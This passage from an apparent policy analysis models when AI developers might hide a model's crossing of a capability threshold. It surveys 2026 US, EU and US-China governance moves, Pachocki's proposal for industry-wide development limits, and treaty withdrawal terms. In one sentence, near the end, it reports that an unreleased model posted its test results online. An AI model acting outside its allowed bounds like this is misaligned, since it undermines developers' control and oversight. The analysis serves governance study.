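G consists mainly of what hiding a crossing avoids, such as lost sales during a delay, spending on new safeguards and rivals gaining ground. A stricter response to declared crossings therefore makes hiding one more tempting. The values of G below are only illustrative.

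| What follows a declaration | G | Detection needed if F is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards with almost no delay | 2 | 4% |
| A short delay | 10 | 20% |
| A six-month pause for the declaring company and its rivals | 15 | 30% |
| A six-month pause for the declaring company alone | 30 | 60% |
| A permanent ban on the model | 60 | Even certain detection is not enough |

A company that declares a crossing loses less by pausing if its rivals have to pause too, because it doesn't fall behind them. This is the strongest practical argument for a shared response to a crossing.

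Punishing a company for the crossing itself can backfire. Let K be a penalty that an honest developer pays for certain and a dishonest one pays only if outsiders find out. Hiding now pays when

G + K > p(F + K)

With G at 10, F at 50 and K at 20, the chance of detection has to reach 30/70, or about 43%, instead of 20%. A penalty that applies only to concealment increases F without making honesty less attractive.

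Protecting those who declare a crossing lowers G. A regulator could promise not to penalise a company for a crossing it reports promptly, keep the technical details confidential, or let staff go on using the model under supervision. Similarly, pilots in the United States who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

F may also shrink over time. If the public learns of a hidden crossing a year later, when several companies sell equally capable models, the company that hid it may lose little.

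The model assumes that the developer knows what its system can do. A company that avoids testing has nothing to declare or hide, so a rule that punishes only concealment gives companies a reason not to test. Any such rule therefore also has to require testing.

### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. While they were still building it, Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a Commerce Department directive, which Axios called rare. Anthropic later released a successor, Fable 5.1.

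The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already previewed the model's abilities, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it. Sam Altman told his staff that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", but that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later.

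Axios' anonymous source said that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were apparently using a well-known model as their line, much as Schelling's work on conspicuous limits would predict. They could do this without agreeing on a definition, but outsiders could not tell how closely a model had to resemble Mythos to qualify. The line will also soon stop being useful, because most leading models will eventually cross it.

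These interventions could raise or lower G. A two-week delay does a developer little harm, and a developer that has worked with officials beforehand may get its approval sooner. But if developers come to expect that showing a strong model to the government will lead to an order to withdraw it, they have a reason to show less.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to supervise themselves. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes a framework with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. F is then the damage to the company's reputation plus an annoyed administration's response, which is hard to predict.

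The European Union has clearer powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

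The largest fine, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales. A delay that cost the company a fifth of its sales would exceed that fine after about 55 days. A company that considered only the fine might therefore hide a crossing even if it was sure the Commission would find out. Losing the European market is a much stronger threat, but it matters less for a model the company never meant to sell, and the Act generally doesn't cover such models.

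American policy may change again after the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that some lawmakers want a Senate committee devoted to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

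### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

A two-day summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But American officials had announced plans for a line the two governments could use to warn each other about AI incidents. The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already co-chaired the first round in September.

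In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said his plans for the next round included sharing methods for testing models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the specific subjects Bessent had named. Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

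Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

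On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The governments scheduled the second round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

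Even if the channel works well, it may not mark a dangerous capability. An incident is something that has already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that can take over a power grid but has only done so in a simulation has caused no incident, so neither government would have to report it. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a related problem in 1988 by agreeing to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles, so notice did not depend on a missile going astray. A comparable AI agreement would require notice when a model passed a named test.

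In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) says China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to capabilities, but a rule that applied only at release would not cover models while they stay inside a company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

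Both governments also want to win the AI competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. A Chinese developer that reported a dangerous capability might reasonably expect Washington to use the report to argue for further restrictions, which would increase G.

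### Pachocki's common limits

Companies could also make an agreement among themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for coordinated limits in an essay on 6 September. According to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he argued that developers had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. On 22 November he went further and proposed an industry standard that would set a first limit on development and define the milestones developers must reach before passing it. He warned that AI might help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

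This is an if-then commitment with an unusual trigger. In the earlier policies, a dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon, triggered specific safeguards. Pachocki would instead use general measures of a model's ability, including perplexity, and make developers stop until they could better understand and monitor their systems. His limit could take effect before anyone had identified a specific danger, but it could also force a company to stop when its model had no dangerous capability.

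Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate advanced models and to challenge each model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) by the time the model is first used. This deadline is better for unreleased models than one set at release, since staff may use a model for months before the public hears of it. He presented the discussion as a way to carry out the White House accord.

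Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Those choices will largely determine which companies the limit restricts. A limit below the level of OpenAI's best model would stop OpenAI at once and let its rivals catch up, while one well above that level would not affect OpenAI at first. Until he or the companies name a number, his support for a limit is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept one that put it at a disadvantage. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may face questions under American antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's approval.

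### Leaving an agreement, or never joining

The main argument for an agreement is that it can change the companies' incentives. If each company knows that the others will stop too, the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge no longer applies. An agreement also settles the response before anybody knows whose model will cross first, so no company has to design a rule that will obviously hurt itself or a rival.

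The parties will eventually want to relax the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how an agreement between China and the NATO countries might handle this. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most of their termination provisions covered withdrawal by a single country.

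Finke wants the condition for relaxing a limit to track the actual risk and to be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. The end of a fixed five-year period is easy to verify, but AI may not have become safer by then. Developers could also spend the last months preparing a burst of new training. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, but governments might reject its judgement as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Pachocki's "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI might track the risk well, but it would be hard to verify.

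Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for what comes next. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to join, but governments may dispute whether a withdrawal is valid, as they have over North Korea's departure from the NPT.

A country that withdraws would have to give four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is short compared with other agreements, at about the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86, but AI developers can replace a leading model in that time.

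A country or company outside the agreement can benefit from everyone else's restraint while it catches up. Members can do little about this if they cannot stop each other's AI development, let alone an outsider's. Finke assumes they cannot, and that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Chips that other members could switch off would provide a stronger sanction, but no working agreement includes them yet.

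Governments were also slow to accept the idea of enforcement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for red lines to be in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described this as unlikely because of American opposition. Trump's promise of joint guardrails weakens that reason for doubt somewhat, but he made it about six weeks before the deadline and did not mention enforcement. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

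### How long would a mark last?

A mark matters less once many other developers have the same capability. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to how long a capability stays out of general circulation. If L is the lag, t₁ the time an evaluator needs to confirm the crossing and t₂ the time the developer takes to disclose it, the time left for anyone else to act is

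T = L − t₁ − t₂

If the lag is 30 weeks, testing takes four weeks and disclosure takes another ten, 16 weeks remain. Ten weeks is realistic because OpenAI took at least that long to disclose that an unreleased model had posted its test results online. A country that gave four months' notice of withdrawal on the day of the disclosure would still be in the agreement when the 16 weeks ended.

The true lag may be longer than seven months. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so the figure leaves out stronger models that American companies keep private. The lag may also be shorter for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws. Niels Provos found such flaws with an open-weight Chinese model soon after the Mythos Preview announcement.

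An if-then commitment has to bind open-weight developers before they publish, including those in countries that have not joined an agreement, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Otherwise, the first company to cross a threshold accepts a delay, and a few months later anyone can download a model with the same capability. Restrictions on chips may lengthen the time before that happens, but they also make China less willing to cooperate.

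A short-lived mark gives a single company much less reason to stop, but it can still serve as a warning. Sixteen weeks is enough time for software makers to fix many serious flaws and for hospitals to install some of the patches. It is too short to replace the ageing control systems in power stations, and probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.
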